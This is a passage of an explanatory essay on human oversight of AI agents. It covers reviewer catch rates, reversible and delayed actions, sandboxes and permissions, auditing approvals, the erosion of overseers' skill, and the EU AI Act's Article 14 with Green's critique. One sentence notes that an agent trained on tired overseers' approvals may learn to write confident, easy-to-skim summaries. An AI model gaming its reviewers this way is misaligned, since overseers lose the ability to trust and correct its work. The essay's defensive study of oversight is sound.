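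Better review can't stop errors that reviewers can't recognize from the proposal, but people often recognize such errors later from their effects. In the first worked example, the reviewer missed 70 of 100 bad proposals and would have missed 40 even with perfect attention. If the company could notice and reverse half of the 70 errors before they did lasting damage, only 35 would remain, fewer than with perfect attention alone.

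The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to make agents' actions reversible. Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions so that a user can undo a whole group at once. Undoing only the last of several connected steps can leave a system in a worse state than before. Others save copies of an agent's memory so that a developer can restore it to a point before an attacker or a mistake corrupted it. The Consensus also says that whoever controls the environment an agent works in should be responsible for reversing the agent's effects as well as stopping it.

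Delaying an action helps when nobody can undo it afterward. In the earlier example, a user who checked on an agent every 20 minutes had a 20% chance of catching an error that stayed reversible for five minutes. If the agent's emails are held for 20 minutes before sending, the same user has a 95% chance of checking in time to stop a bad one. Every good email also leaves 20 minutes late, so delays suit actions that are rarely urgent.

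Limited permissions work even if nobody is watching. An agent that writes a weekly sales report can't send out customers' addresses if it can read only the sales totals. Deciding in advance what the agent will need is the hard part. Anthropic says that its sandbox, which closes an agent off from the rest of the computer, is safe but takes a lot of maintenance because users must configure each new capability. It also says that giving the agent network access breaks the isolation. Users who tire of configuring permissions may grant much broader ones than the task requires.

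A company can combine these measures by asking for approval only for actions it can't undo. Bengio and colleagues describe Singaporean government guidance that calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and anything else the user specifies. They also cite Anthropic research which found that experienced users automatically approved actions more often but also interrupted agents more often. These users have moved toward stepping in only when something looks wrong, so they depend more on being able to undo an action if they notice the problem late.

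Bengio and colleagues compile developers' practices and governments' recommendations, but don't measure how much harm these have prevented. The argument for them is still strong, because a working backup helps even if the reviewer wasn't paying attention when they approved the action, as long as someone notices the damage while the backup still exists.

### Auditing what reviewers approved

An audit can reveal kinds of mistake that planted errors miss because nobody thought to include them, if an expert with more time and information than the reviewer examines a random sample of approved proposals. In the worked example, 70 of the 9,772 approved proposals were bad. An auditor who checked 1,000 approved proposals at random and recognized every error would expect to find about seven bad ones.

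Even this large sample gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. Seven errors in 1,000 are compatible with about 28 to 140 errors among all the approved proposals. Since the reviewer caught 30, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 18% to 52%. The audit would take 500 hours at half an hour per proposal. A company can use that time better by sampling a larger share of the approvals that could do serious harm, then correcting for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall rate.

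The auditor also needs some independence from the original review. An auditor who starts with the agent's explanation may accept it for the same reasons the first reviewer did. Knowing that every sampled proposal passed may also lead the auditor to expect nothing wrong. Including some rejected proposals, without telling the auditor which ones they are, would help counter that expectation.

The retro-inspection described earlier is field evidence that a second code review can find real defects after ordinary development has finished, but it does not show what share of the remaining defects such a review finds.

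Cancer screening comes closer to a complete audit, because doctors eventually diagnose many of the cancers that radiologists missed. Experts estimate that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of these later cancers on the previous mammogram, according to ecancer. If this held for the standard group in the Swedish trial, about 80% of the cancers were recognizable at screening, and the radiologists found more than 90% of those. Perfect attention would then have raised the catch rate by only five to eight percentage points. The real gain might be smaller, since a tumor is easier to see once a doctor knows where it is. A company can use an audit that separates recognizable errors from unrecognizable ones to decide whether to improve its reviewers' attention or the information they receive.

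Audits should also guide how much freedom an agent gets. Bengio and colleagues describe relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. But a long record of approvals is weak evidence of reliability if the reviewers didn't read what they approved. An audit that finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen actions is better evidence, although it only rules out an error rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence.

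### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

Most of these changes depend on a reviewer who knows the work well enough to recognize a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents gradually weakens this ability. Someone who hands work to an agent gets fewer chances to search for evidence, compare explanations and solve problems, and newcomers may never learn to do these things well.

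Training on a tired overseer's approvals could make this worse, because the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

The argument extends Bainbridge's point about factory operators to AI agents, and Mitchell and colleagues support it with a wide range of research. Some of their evidence is indirect. They cite early findings of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is a poor substitute for measuring how well people catch an agent's errors. They also rely on developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. A direct test would follow reviewers for months, have some of them regularly do the work unaided, and compare the share of planted errors each group catches.

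Regular unaided work is one of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose, along with several changes to the overseer's job:

- Enforced breaks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes supervision among several people.
- Rotation between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI.
- Separate roles, so that the person who approves an agent's work doesn't also benefit from its approval.
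- Targets that reward careful review, in place of targets for the amount of output.

They combine these with many of the measures above, including recording a judgment first, planting errors and auditing past decisions. They consider breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits especially useful because these still work when the overseer's judgment has already declined. The proposals draw on related research, and no one has tested them as a whole. They also note early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, which could make companies reluctant to sell such systems.

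One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent acts and asks for authorization, which is harder to follow. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The pace of change is a good reason not to wait for users to adapt, but it doesn't rule out users developing better habits.

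Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but argue that they won't solve the problem, because explanations can create false trust and no interface can give a tired person a rest. The experiments on explanations and agent traces described earlier support the claim about false trust.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has yet demonstrated such alignment, and that training on people's preferences can't produce it if they approve whatever sounds fluent and confident. They also recommend that developers check approvals against an independent measure of quality, which would reduce this problem.

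### What the law asks of overseers

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Besides being able to override and stop a system, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. The oversight measures should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and use. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by face recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

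These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

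Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that duties of this kind can make matters worse. Drawing on research into how people use algorithms, Green concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. The promise of oversight may still reassure the public and let an agency adopt a system that would otherwise look too inaccurate or unfair. Agencies can also take credit for the algorithm when it works and blame the employee who used it when it fails.

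In one of Green's examples, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators for sloppy work, although by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. In another, a Wisconsin court let judges use a score predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The court upheld one sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that such a score is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so.

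Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before they start. If an algorithm is too unreliable to use without constant correction, the agency should improve it or give it up.

Article 14 partly answers Green, because it directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements. A provider can't use a human reviewer as an excuse to ignore rules on accuracy or data quality. How well this works in practice depends largely on whether regulators enforce those rules.

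Another reply is that oversight can work under conditions that a company can check. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four. The overseer needs the power to prevent the harm, enough knowledge to see when and how to act, the self-control to follow through, and the intention to act. A driver with half a second to brake lacks the power, and a user who sees only a misleading summary lacks the knowledge. If a company can show that its overseers meet all four conditions, Green's charge of false security is much weaker.

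This reply supports Green's demand for evidence more than it refutes it. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but it sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure one. A provider might therefore try to comply by providing a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias, without finding out how many errors the overseers miss.
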